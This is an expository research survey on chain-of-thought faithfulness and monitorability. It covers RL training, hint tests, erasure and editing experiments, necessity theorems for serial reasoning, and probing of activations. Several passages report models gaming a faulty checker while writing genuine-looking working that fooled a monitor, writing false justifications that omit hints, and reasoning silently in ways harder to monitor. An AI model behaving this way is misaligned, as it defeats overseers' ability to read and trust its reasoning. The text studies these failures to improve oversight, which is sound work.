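If a certain kind of rationale raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, reinforcement learning on correct answers rewards attempts that contain it three times as often as attempts that don't, so the model learns to write it more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes this training as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. The next-token loss on existing text does not reward a rationale for leading the model to a correct answer.

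The reward doesn't depend on how the model got the answer. A model that is right 90% of the time by recall gets the same average reward as one that is right 90% of the time by using the rationale it wrote. The formula also makes every token of a successful rationale more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing to the answer.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a model can learn to give answers that don't follow from its written working. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems with a deliberately faulty checker, which accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and they put hints about this in the prompt. The model learned to write working that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the fault. A second model,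 which read the working for signs of cheating, became much less accurate at detecting it. This happened even when the reward depended only on the checker's verdict, so nothing in the training had encouraged the model to hide the exploit.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on checkable answers can increase monitorability, which is how well a reader of the rationale can predict some property of the model's behaviour. It found negligible gains from excessively hard tasks, and Anwar and colleagues had kept only problems that a comparison model solved at most a tenth of the time. But higher monitorability often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning text. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but a rationale can become more informative to readers without becoming more important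 to the answer.

### Rewarding the missing link

Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for rationales that are informative about the output. For each question, the model writes 16 rationales, and each output o earns

log p(o | z, x) − log [average of p(o | z(k), x) over the 16 rationales]

If an output has a probability of 0.9 given its own rationale and 0.3 on average across all 16 rationales, the reward is log 3, or 1.10 nats, before scaling. If all 16 rationales make the output equally likely, the reward is zero. In the triangle example, the reward would probably be zero, because almost any sensible derivation leads to 30, whether or not the model uses that derivation.

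The experimenters tested this under difficult conditions by also rewarding rationales that the monitoring model judged to be honest. Used alone, that reward had taught the model to fool the monitor. With the information reward added, cheating never became established on the mathematics problems. In a programming task, where the model could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible tests, it stopped cheating. Cheating decreased but did not disappear when the model translated theorems into Lean, a formal language.

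They also had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how completely each rationale accounted for its answer. Compared with training against the monitor alone, the information reward raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.60 in programming and from 0.97 to 2.47 in Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 in mathematics. The mathematics rationales that fooled the monitor had already scored highly, which suggests that the rating measures how complete a rationale looks more than how honest it is.

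An obvious way to cheat the new reward is to repeat the answer in the rationale. In a separate test on science questions, the experimenters told gpt-oss-120b that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of rationales with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated information rose from 0.051 to 0.064. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and Anwar and colleagues do not consider the increase meaningful. But they acknowledge a deeper limitation. A rationale can be informative about an output because it explains the output after the fact or quotes from it. The reward does not measure the computation that connects the two.

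Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, bring in that computation. They used simple classifiers trained on activations to judge whether a model had followed a particular strategy, and they trained it to make its rationale agree with the classifier's verdict. Two of their three methods used the reward

r = (reward for a correct answer) + λ · [1 if the rationale and the verdict agree, otherwise 0]

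with λ set to 1. The third simply fine-tuned the model on its own responses in which the two agreed. The tasks were questions that require two facts in succession, multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and multiplication of two-digit numbers. Across three models of 8 or 9 billion weights, the best method for each combination of model and task improved agreement by 25.5% on average, and accuracy rose or fell only slightly in most cases.

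Agreement can improve because the text changes or because the computation changes. To find out which had happened, Hong and colleagues intervened on the relevant part of each strategy, for example by putting wrong partial products into a written multiplication, and counted how often the output changed. The percentages below are for examples in which agreement had improved.

| Task | Gain in agreement score with the best method (maximum score 1) | Outputs that changed, before training | Outputs that changed, after training |
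|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts in succession | 0.120 to 0.241 | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Misleading hint | 0.094 to 0.155 | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.088 to 0.111 | 29.0% | 72.0% |

On the first two tasks, the models mostly learned to change their reports. For example, they stopped claiming to have gone through an intermediate fact that the classifier could not find. In multiplication, they began to use the partial products they had previously written down but bypassed. The jump from 29% to 72% is probably exaggerated because the examples were selected for having improved, but the full test set showed a smaller change in the same direction. Training on either of the first two tasks improved agreement on the other but did not help with multiplication, and training on multiplication helped little with either.

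The classifiers correctly labeled about 83% to 91% of new examples, so some of the training rewarded agreement with a wrong label. A model might also learn to earn the reward without changing its strategy. However, agreement also improved under other measurements, and the multiplication result would be hard to explain that way. The reward is the same whether a model corrects its account of its method or changes its method to fit the account, and only the interventions showed which had happened.

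## Checking whether the answer depends on the written text

Before asking whether the model used the 13 in step 5, an investigator should check whether it needed to write any steps. The simplest test is to ask for the perimeter with no working. If the model has no setting that turns reasoning off, the investigator can close its reasoning section immediately and make it answer. If the model still outputs "30" every time, it can reach the answer without the text, although it may still use the text when it has written some. If it never outputs "30", it needs something the text provides.

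For some tasks, theory predicts the result of this test, because no transformer can do those tasks in one pass once the input is long enough.

### Why one pass is not enough for a long list of moves

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row and can be moved in two ways. A front shift moves the first three cups one place to the right and brings the third round to the front. A back shift does the same with the last three. Starting from ABCDE, a front shift gives CABDE, and a back shift then gives CAEBD. Doing the back shift first gives EABCD instead. Because the order matters, the final row can't be worked out just by counting how many moves of each kind a list contains.

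Combinations of these moves produce 60 different rearrangements, a set mathematicians call A5. The task is to find the combined effect of a list of n rearrangements from this set. It's easy with a pencil, because each new row depends only on the previous row and the next rearrangement.

A single pass can't keep such a record if the list is long, because a longer list gives each layer more positions to work on but doesn't add layers. Theorists therefore model a pass as a shallow circuit, a network of logic gates whose size may grow with the input but whose depth stays fixed. Depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting easy, so a shallow circuit can add up a long list of numbers, but counting doesn't solve the cup problem.

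He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this into a limit on accuracy. If y(x) is the correct answer to input x, the ceiling of a task is

ceiling = highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all shallow circuits C

For A5 the ceiling is 1/60, or 1.67%, plus a term that vanishes as the list grows, so on long lists a shallow circuit can do little better than guess. If majority gates are allowed, this ceiling depends on the assumption that shallow circuits are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

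### The case that the text is the computation

A chain of T tokens gives the model T sequential passes. He and colleagues prove three theorems about what the chain must then contribute. The theorems hold for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, regardless of its training.

The necessity theorem shows that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling when its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question. On A5, this means the model can only guess. The theorem holds because a shallow circuit can produce the replacement text, the pass that reads it is also shallow, and two shallow circuits in a row make another shallow circuit.

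The depth theorem is about how the chain came to be written. Suppose a shallow procedure tries to imitate the model's chains, and let η be the distance between the two distributions of text, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ η

A model that always solves A5 has an accuracy of 1, so η must be at least 1 − 1/60, or about 0.983. No shallow procedure could write chains that resemble this model's. The tokens in the model's chains must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

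Locality also applies to the last stage. The model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, and that pass is also shallow, so the chain must already contain the answer in a form that a shallow circuit can read.

This is the strongest argument for treating the text as the computation. If a model can name the final row after a very long list of moves, it can't have worked out the answer in its first pass and written an explanation afterwards, and it can't have done all the work in its last pass either. It did the serial part of the reasoning through the written tokens, so there is no complete hidden version for the text to misreport.

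The argument doesn't imply that a person can read the text, and He and colleagues state explicitly that the chain need not be faithful or legible. The theorems would still hold if a model numbered the 60 rearrangements in a private order and wrote only the numbers, or if it surrounded the useful record with false remarks about its method.

### What happened when researchers erased the chain

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to test these predictions, using lists of up to 128 elements. They compared A5 with two other sets of 60 elements for which a shallow circuit can find the combined effect. One is addition modulo 60, in which totals wrap around like minutes on a clock. The other, A4 × Z5, combines a small set of rearrangements with addition modulo 5.

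| Task | Ceiling | Trained with a chain | Same model, chain erased | Trained without a chain, 128 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 100% | 100% | about 1.7% | 100% |
| A4 × Z5 | 100% | 100% | about 1.7% | 25% |
| A5 | about 1.7% | 100% | about 1.7% | about 1.7% |

The A5 results match the theory closely. Models also fell to chance without their chains after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

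In the addition row, a model trained with a chain failed completely without it, even though another model of the same kind could do the task with no chain. The erasure test therefore showed that this model relied on its text, but not that the task required any. In the middle row, a shallow solution exists but training failed to find it, so a model can need text for a task that is theoretically possible without it.

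Without a chain, deeper networks could follow longer A5 lists, up to about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These models had received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these limits.

A network with eight layers has too few layers to follow 110 moves at one move per layer, so it must combine several moves at once. Even when a model solves the cup problem internally, its computation may therefore look nothing like a written list of rows.

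### Node by node or layer by layer

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, explain the possible advantages of such a parallel method. They represent a computation as a graph in which each node calculates a value from earlier nodes. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it.

One method for a list of 128 moves combines neighbouring moves into 64 pairs, then combines the pairs into 32 groups of four, and so on until one rearrangement remains. This takes 127 combinations but only seven rounds, because all the combinations within a round can happen at the same time.

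When a model writes out a chain, it works through such a graph one node at a time. At each step, attention retrieves the earlier results from the text, the feed-forward layers calculate the new one, and the model writes it down. The number of steps is proportional to the graph's size, so this graph would take on the order of 127 steps.

The alternative is latent thought, in which a model feeds its activations back into its own layers instead of writing tokens. A vector can hold the results of many nodes at once, so the model can work through the graph one layer at a time. The number of loops is then proportional to the graph's depth, which would be on the order of seven. Xu and Sato prove that latent thought has this advantage over a written chain for a broad class of problems. If the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the input size, a written chain can solve only problems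 that a shallow circuit can solve, while latent thought can solve others as well.

A drawback of the construction is that it allows a different network for each input length, and the network may need many more weights to hold the parallel results. The paper also finds that written chains have an advantage because they involve random draws, which let a model estimate the number of solutions to some problems where a deterministic latent process cannot.

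For the necessity argument, the comparison means that a hard task requires serial depth, but that depth need not come from words. Ordinary transformers can gain serial depth only by writing tokens. A model that repeats its layers is still shallow if the number of repetitions is fixed, as He and colleagues point out, but not if that number grows with the input.

### From cups to ordinary questions

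The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. The triangle question needs only two squares, a few sums and a square root, which a model with 36 layers might compute in one pass even if it has never seen the triangle. The theory therefore gives no reason to think the triangle rationale was necessary.

He and colleagues also gave the A5 task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, describing each element as a rotation of an object. The largest model was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. Without their chains, none of the models scored above 3% at any length. The same thing happened on the two tasks that a shallow circuit can solve, so the limit on what one pass can compute can't be the whole explanation. These models needed to write out their steps because of what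 they had learned, and probably not because four rotations are too many for one pass.

When the experimenters replaced the chains with filler on mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, the competition described earlier, and by 69 on the 2025 one. On MATH-500, a set of generally easier problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points for Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their chains, and Qwen3-32B solved the most. The content of the text clearly has a large effect on these models' accuracy on hard problems. But these results are averages over a benchmark, so an investigator judging one rationale still needs to know whether the model could have answered that question without writing out its reasoning.

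### Editing the text

More specific tests change part of the rationale and keep the rest. Lanham and colleagues used four such edits in 2023, and the table applies them to the triangle example.

| Edit | What the investigator does | What would suggest that the answer depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keeps steps 1 to 4 and makes the model answer | The answer is often wrong |
| Inserted error | Changes 13 to 14 in step 5 and lets the model continue | The answer is 31 |
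| Paraphrase | Rewords the steps but keeps their meaning | The answer stays at 30 if the model uses the meaning, and may change if it uses the exact wording |
| Filler | Replaces the steps with dots of the same length | The answer is often wrong |

The models relied heavily on the written text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, which counts against the idea that the models had hidden useful information in their choice of words. Filler text did not reproduce the benefit of the chain. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models depended on the text less. These models date from 2023 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, so the results are a poor guide to current models, although researchers still use the same edits.

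An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Suppose the investigator changes the 13 to 14 and the model still answers 30. It may have recalled the perimeter, taken the square root of the 169 still in step 4, or detected and corrected the error, which would require close use of the text. If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model can reach the answer without that step. But it may still have used the step when it was there, because a backup route may supply the answer once the step is gone.

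A changed answer is better evidence, but the model may do badly just because the edited input is strange. It may never have seen a reasoning section full of dots, for example. He et al. tried four ways of erasing the chain, and the accuracies differed by at most 11 percentage points. That makes it less likely that one odd replacement caused the collapse in accuracy, though all four were unlike the text the model would have written.

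An investigator can also choose edits that look more natural. One way to check this is to measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher for text that the model predicts less well. If an edited rationale has much higher perplexity than the original, the model's answer may change because the text is unusual.

### What survives when the order changes

Truncation can also measure something other than whether the model used the steps. He et al. cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning chains on the 2024 AIME and made the model answer immediately.

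| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Problems whose answer already appeared in the kept text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two columns of results rise together. The simplest explanation is that the model usually succeeded by finding an answer it had already written. This agrees with the locality theorem and suggests that answers emerged gradually rather than being fixed at the start, but we can infer little from it about which earlier steps produced them.

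The shuffling experiments suggest the same. When the experimenters put the sentences of a chain in random order, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model on any benchmark. Nobody could follow a proof with its sentences shuffled, but the final pass only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. When they shuffled the individual tokens, accuracy fell to the level reached with an empty chain, even though the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

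The sentence shuffle doesn't show that the order of reasoning is unimportant, because the model had already written the chain in order, and each sentence may have depended on the ones before it. In the triangle rationale, shuffling the finished steps would leave "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" intact, and the model could copy the 30. To test whether step 5 matters to step 6, the investigator has to edit step 5 before the model writes step 6, and then let the model continue.

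### A reasoning horizon

If the answer appears before the chain ends, the remaining text may have little effect on it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to find where this happens. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell.

Their measure uses the raw scores that the model gives to tokens before softmax. The margin m is the score of the correct answer minus that of its best competitor, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The effect of an edit is

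100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75%. If it rises from 4 to 6, the effect is −50%, meaning the corrupted text made the model more confident in the right answer.

The tasks were school arithmetic problems, deductions about invented categories, and closing a sequence of brackets. A typical edit changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". To avoid strange text, Ye and colleagues accepted only edits that changed the length by at most two tokens. They also limited the edited text's perplexity to 1.5 times the original's for arithmetic and 3.5 times for the other tasks.

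They define the reasoning horizon as the step after the first at which corruption has the greatest average effect. They report that this step falls 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later text has little effect or even a harmful one. But dividing the steps they list by the length of each chain gives a much wider range.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
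| Arithmetic, 8 steps | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| Brackets, 12 steps | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Deduction, 16 steps | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Only three of the nine values lie between 70% and 85%. In two cases, the last step had the greatest effect, so there was no later text that could be unimportant. The study used 100 examples per task and three models that are small by current standards. It supports the modest claim that some steps matter more than others, but it doesn't show that a rationale reliably stops mattering at 70% to 85%.

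The experimenters also removed everything after the corrupted step, so the score combines the effect of the error with that of the missing text. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score might mean the model made little use of the step, or that the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer. In the triangle rationale, corrupting the 30 in step 6 might have little effect because the model can add up the sides in step 5. A low score would then not show that step 6 was false or that the model skipped the addition.

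The oddest result came from Gemma 2 on the deduction task. It was right 99% of the time, but corrupting its chain had an average effect of −52.5%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had computed the answer in advance and that the text then interfered. They may be right, but a corrupted statement can also favour the correct answer by accident. One of their edits replaces "every" with "no", which could push a model towards "false" on questions where that is the correct answer.

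### When the sub-answers appear

Another way to test for a prepared answer is to look for it in the activations before the model starts writing. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) did this in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, using symbolic arithmetic problems in which the value of one variable depends on another. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from the activations, and recorded when the probes could first predict each value.

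Probes could find single-step answers before the chain began, while answers that took several steps appeared as the model wrote. This fits the view that writing helps produce the answer to the harder parts of a problem. It gives less reason to trust rationales for easy problems, since the model may already have the value that a step is supposed to derive.

The time at which a value appears doesn't show whether the model used it. A probe may find a value that has no effect on the answer, or miss one that is present in a form it can't detect. Still, the study shows why the question of whether a model reasoned before or while writing may have no single answer, even for one problem. A model could have computed the hypotenuse by the start and work out the perimeter only later.

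### Filler that does help

Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use it. They trained small models on artificial tasks, including checking whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the models could solve problems they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately.

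The dots work because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. A model looking for three items that add up to zero can check different combinations at different positions in parallel, then collect the results. The text of the dots contains no intermediate results, because it is the same for every input.

He and colleagues explain that filler, such as a row of dots, gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Dots can therefore help with a parallel search but not with a list of moves too long for the available layers. Replacing a rationale with dots helps test whether its content improves accuracy. If dots work as well as words, the model may need only the extra positions. If they don't help, the content of the words may matter, or the model may not have learned to use dots. Pfau and colleagues needed special training data to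 teach a model to use them, so an ordinary model's failure to benefit from dots is weak evidence against hidden parallel computation.

The result with dots also weakens the assumption that when a readable explanation improves accuracy, the model must have used the steps it wrote. A model could write a sensible explanation while using its token positions for an unrelated search, as it did with the dots. Accuracy would then improve even though the written steps played no part in the answer.

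### Adding a hint

A hint test adds a hint to the question, and the model writes its own rationale. If the hint changes the answer, the investigator knows one cause of the new answer and can check whether the rationale mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early version of this check in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one condition, they made "(A)" the correct option in every worked example in the prompt. In another, the prompt suggested a particular answer. These biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points on 13 tasks. The models' explanations for their wrong answers almost never mentioned the bias.

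In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by comparing their answers with and without a hint. They examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

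If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and 10 of those 40 rationales mention the hint, the mention rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint made a difference. Random sampling can also change an answer, so the investigator has to repeat the question without the hint to find out how often that happens.

A low rate of disclosure shows that these rationales often left out a cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's objection applies here because the other steps may still be true. As Exame notes, they also found that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model's output never mentions it.

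Suppose a prompt for the triangle includes the false hint that the perimeter is 32, and the model writes that the hypotenuse is 15. The model then adds 5 + 12 + 15 and answers 32. The hint changed the answer by changing step 5, and the model may have reached 32 from there by doing the sum in step 6. Its rationale describes that last step accurately but omits why the hypotenuse became 15. In the earlier example, the model wrote 13 and then copied 32 from the hint instead of using the sum. A test that checks only whether a rationale mentions the hint scores both the same.

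A model might also mention a hint out of habit, even when the hint had no effect on its answer. Disclosure is evidence about how complete the written reasoning is, but the investigator still has to check the steps separately. The rates come from tests of early 2025 models with particular hints, so they aren't estimates of how often a current model's ordinary reasoning is false.

### Models that need less text

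As models improve, the test that opened this section, asking for an answer with no working, gives less evidence that they need written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that ability without a written chain rises as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some architectural changes raise it too. The base model is the model after training on existing text but before reinforcement learning.

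OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the logarithm of perplexity on the company's main evaluation text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. This fall is plausibly linked to silent reasoning. Existing text often gives a result without the steps that led to it, so a model that predicts such results well has to do more of the reasoning within a forward pass.

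The effect had already become a public concern with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. A LessWrong commentary, *astra is hard to monitor*, described the model as much better than its predecessor at working without a chain of thought and at controlling what it writes in one.

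The same commentary reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a form of the latent thought that Xu and Sato analysed, in which a model passes activations through some of its layers more than once. According to the commentary, OpenAI denied that this or any other architectural change had made Astra harder to monitor, and attributed the decline in monitorability to greater capability. However, the November post says that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain. Both statements can be true, since such changes may not account for Astra's decline, but the post makes it harder to treat architecture as irrelevant.

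None of this refutes the necessity theorem. A better base model with the same number of layers is still a shallow circuit, and so is a model that repeats its layers a fixed number of times. Both will have to write out intermediate steps for a long enough list of cup moves, but fewer practical tasks will require it. If an older model needed text for a problem with ten dependent steps and a newer one can solve it in a single pass, the text has become optional for that problem.

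So an investigator can't use one model's results to decide whether another model needs written working. The test without working has to use the same model, preferably on many versions of the problem with different numbers. For the triangle, these should include legs such as 20 and 99, whose perimeter the model is less likely to have memorized. If the model fails on those without working but succeeds with it, the text probably matters for unfamiliar triangles, though the model could still recall 30 for the familiar one.

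OpenAI also considers a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning an imperfect proxy for whether a reader can catch it misbehaving. It says the same of the model's ability to control its chain, which reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase. It nevertheless expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their chains. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that models with more control over their chains were not always better at evading a monitor. It also reports OpenAI's earlier finding that a smaller model that writes a long chain can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but the long chain takes more computation, which creates economic pressure against using it.

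A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still use them when it does write them. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12, it could answer 30 with no working on one run, and on another write that the hypotenuse is 13 and add it to the legs. Testing the model without written steps can show that it doesn't need them, but not which activations carried the 13 on the second run.

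## Finding a reasoning step in distributed activations

An investigator has to find the 13 in the network's activations before asking whether it contributed to the answer. A single neuron, one unit of the network, could become active when the hypotenuse is 13, but training doesn't require the network to have such a neuron. A general-purpose model also deals with far more facts and concepts than there are entries in its residual stream, so there are too few to give each its own. In gpt-oss-120b, the residual stream has only 2,880 entries at each position.

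### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition makes room by letting features share dimensions. The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, each with a vector of length 1, at angles of 120 degrees:

u = (1, 0)

v = (−0.5, 0.87)

w = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two feature vectors is −0.5. The network stores the sum of the active features' vectors. To read one feature, a later neuron takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's vector and sets any negative result to zero.

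| Active features | Stored sum | Reading of u | Reading of v | Reading of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u at half strength | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| u and v | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u, v and w | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, it doesn't interfere with the readings of the other two, because its overlap with them is negative and negative readings are set to zero. When u and v are both active, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. A neuron that reads only u then gets the same input as when u alone is active at half strength. If all three features are active, they cancel out and the network can't recover any of them.

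This arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 1% of the inputs that have any active feature. If each is active on half of all inputs, that figure is 57%.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn this trade-off in training. The networks had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When many features were active at once, the networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser (each active on fewer inputs), the networks kept more of them despite the interference.

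Interference is much weaker in a large network. Two random vectors of length 1 with 2,880 entries typically have a dot product of about 0.02, positive or negative, compared with −0.5 in the plane. But the interference accumulates, so a hundred other active features would typically shift a reading by about 0.19.

A network can also spread information over several neurons when it has plenty of room. Suppose that two neurons store the hypotenuse c and the shorter leg a as mixtures:

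n₁ = 0.6c − 0.8a

n₂ = 0.8c + 0.6a

For the 5, 12, 13 triangle, the neuron activations are n₁ = 3.8 and n₂ = 13.4. Neither equals 13 or 5, but 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ is exactly 13. This is a distributed representation without superposition, because there are only two quantities in two dimensions. In a language model, an investigator should expect distributed representations and superposition together.

### The argument that there is no separate step to find

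Philosophers were debating a version of this problem in the 1980s. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to classify 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", as true or false. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

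The network's knowledge consists of 68 connection weights and five biases, which are constants added to the units' inputs. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights and biases differed from the first network's, and no single part of it held the extra fact. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition caused an answer.

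They contrasted this with how we ordinarily explain people's conclusions. In their example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, but Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and the train no longer runs. If Clouseau decides that the butler is lying, we assume that he might have inferred it from either fact or from both, and that one of these explanations is correct. We make the same assumption when we ask whether a model got 30 from the hypotenuse or from memory. If the argument applies to transformers, that question may have no answer.

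Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that this would follow if human memory worked like their network, and took no position on whether it does. They conceded that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

Some critics suggested that the code was the pattern of activity in the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" is (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues replied that people hold beliefs for years, while this pattern exists only when the network is processing that proposition. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of belief, but it doesn't rule out a reasoning step, because "hypotenuse = 13" only has to exist while the model is working on this triangle. Their network also had no intermediate results to find, since it went from a proposition to a verdict through one small layer.

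A related dispute concerned whether networks replace symbols or merely implement them. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that a network typically uses many "subsymbols" where a traditional theory has one symbol. He compared traditional theories to classical mechanics and network models to the more accurate quantum mechanics. The same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the traditional view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* by pointing out that thought is systematic, so that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. They argued that this requires representations built from reusable parts, as sentences are, and that network models could at most describe how those representations are implemented. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for network theories, which fail if they can't explain systematicity and offer no alternative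 to a language of thought if they explain it by implementing one.

Someone can judge a rationale without settling this dispute. If a network represents the length of the hypotenuse in its activations and uses it to find the perimeter, including that step in the rationale is accurate, even if symbols are not the most fundamental description of the network.

A variable can also be a separate cause without having its own neuron. In the two-neuron example, adding 4 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the stored values to 6.2 and 16.6. This raises the hypotenuse from 13 to 17 and leaves the leg at 5. The direction (0.6, 0.8) therefore acts as a variable that an investigator can change independently. A variable that needs several directions occupies a subspace. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that the logical form of an argument occupies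 such a subspace, and that steering based on it also works in languages outside the training data.

Asking which step caused an answer may therefore make sense for some networks but not others. Researchers have several tools to test this in a given network, but all of them can give misleading results.

### Reading a value with a probe

A linear probe for the hypotenuse of 13 has the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

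where h is a vector of activations and sigmoid converts the result into a probability. The investigator records h for many triangles, labels each one according to whether its hypotenuse is 13, and fits w and b. If the probe then works on new examples, the activations contain information that predicts the label.

When a model answers, it may not use information that a probe can find in its activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from lists of premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions well, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

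The table gives the AUC for three ways of judging validity. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the experimenters read | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.500 |
| Its score for YES minus its score for NO | 0.887 |
| The probe on layer 18 | 0.964 |

The middle row shows that most of the information had reached the output. Valid conclusions tended to have a larger margin between YES and NO, but the margin was above zero on every trial, so the model always chose YES. With a higher threshold, fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins to centre on zero. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy was 90.2%, close to the probe's 89.8%.

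Most of the verdict was in the output scores and was lost when they were thresholded into answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's. Someone who compared the probe only with the answers would have missed this and might have concluded that the model was hiding its verdict.

The probe also succeeded partly because some conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. A probe on activations from inputs without the premises reached 0.817. When an invalid conclusion differed from the valid one only in who did what to whom, that probe fell to 0.592, while the probe with the premises reached 0.915. So the activations contained a judgment based on the premises. But Villuri and colleagues did not change any activations, and the tasks were artificial.

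*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to almost every question about short chains of relations, even though probes could often recover the correct answer from its activations nearly perfectly. When the model gave different answers to a question and an equivalent version of it, copying late activations from the original into the equivalent version often restored the original answer. This intervention provides better evidence than probing that the activations affected the output.

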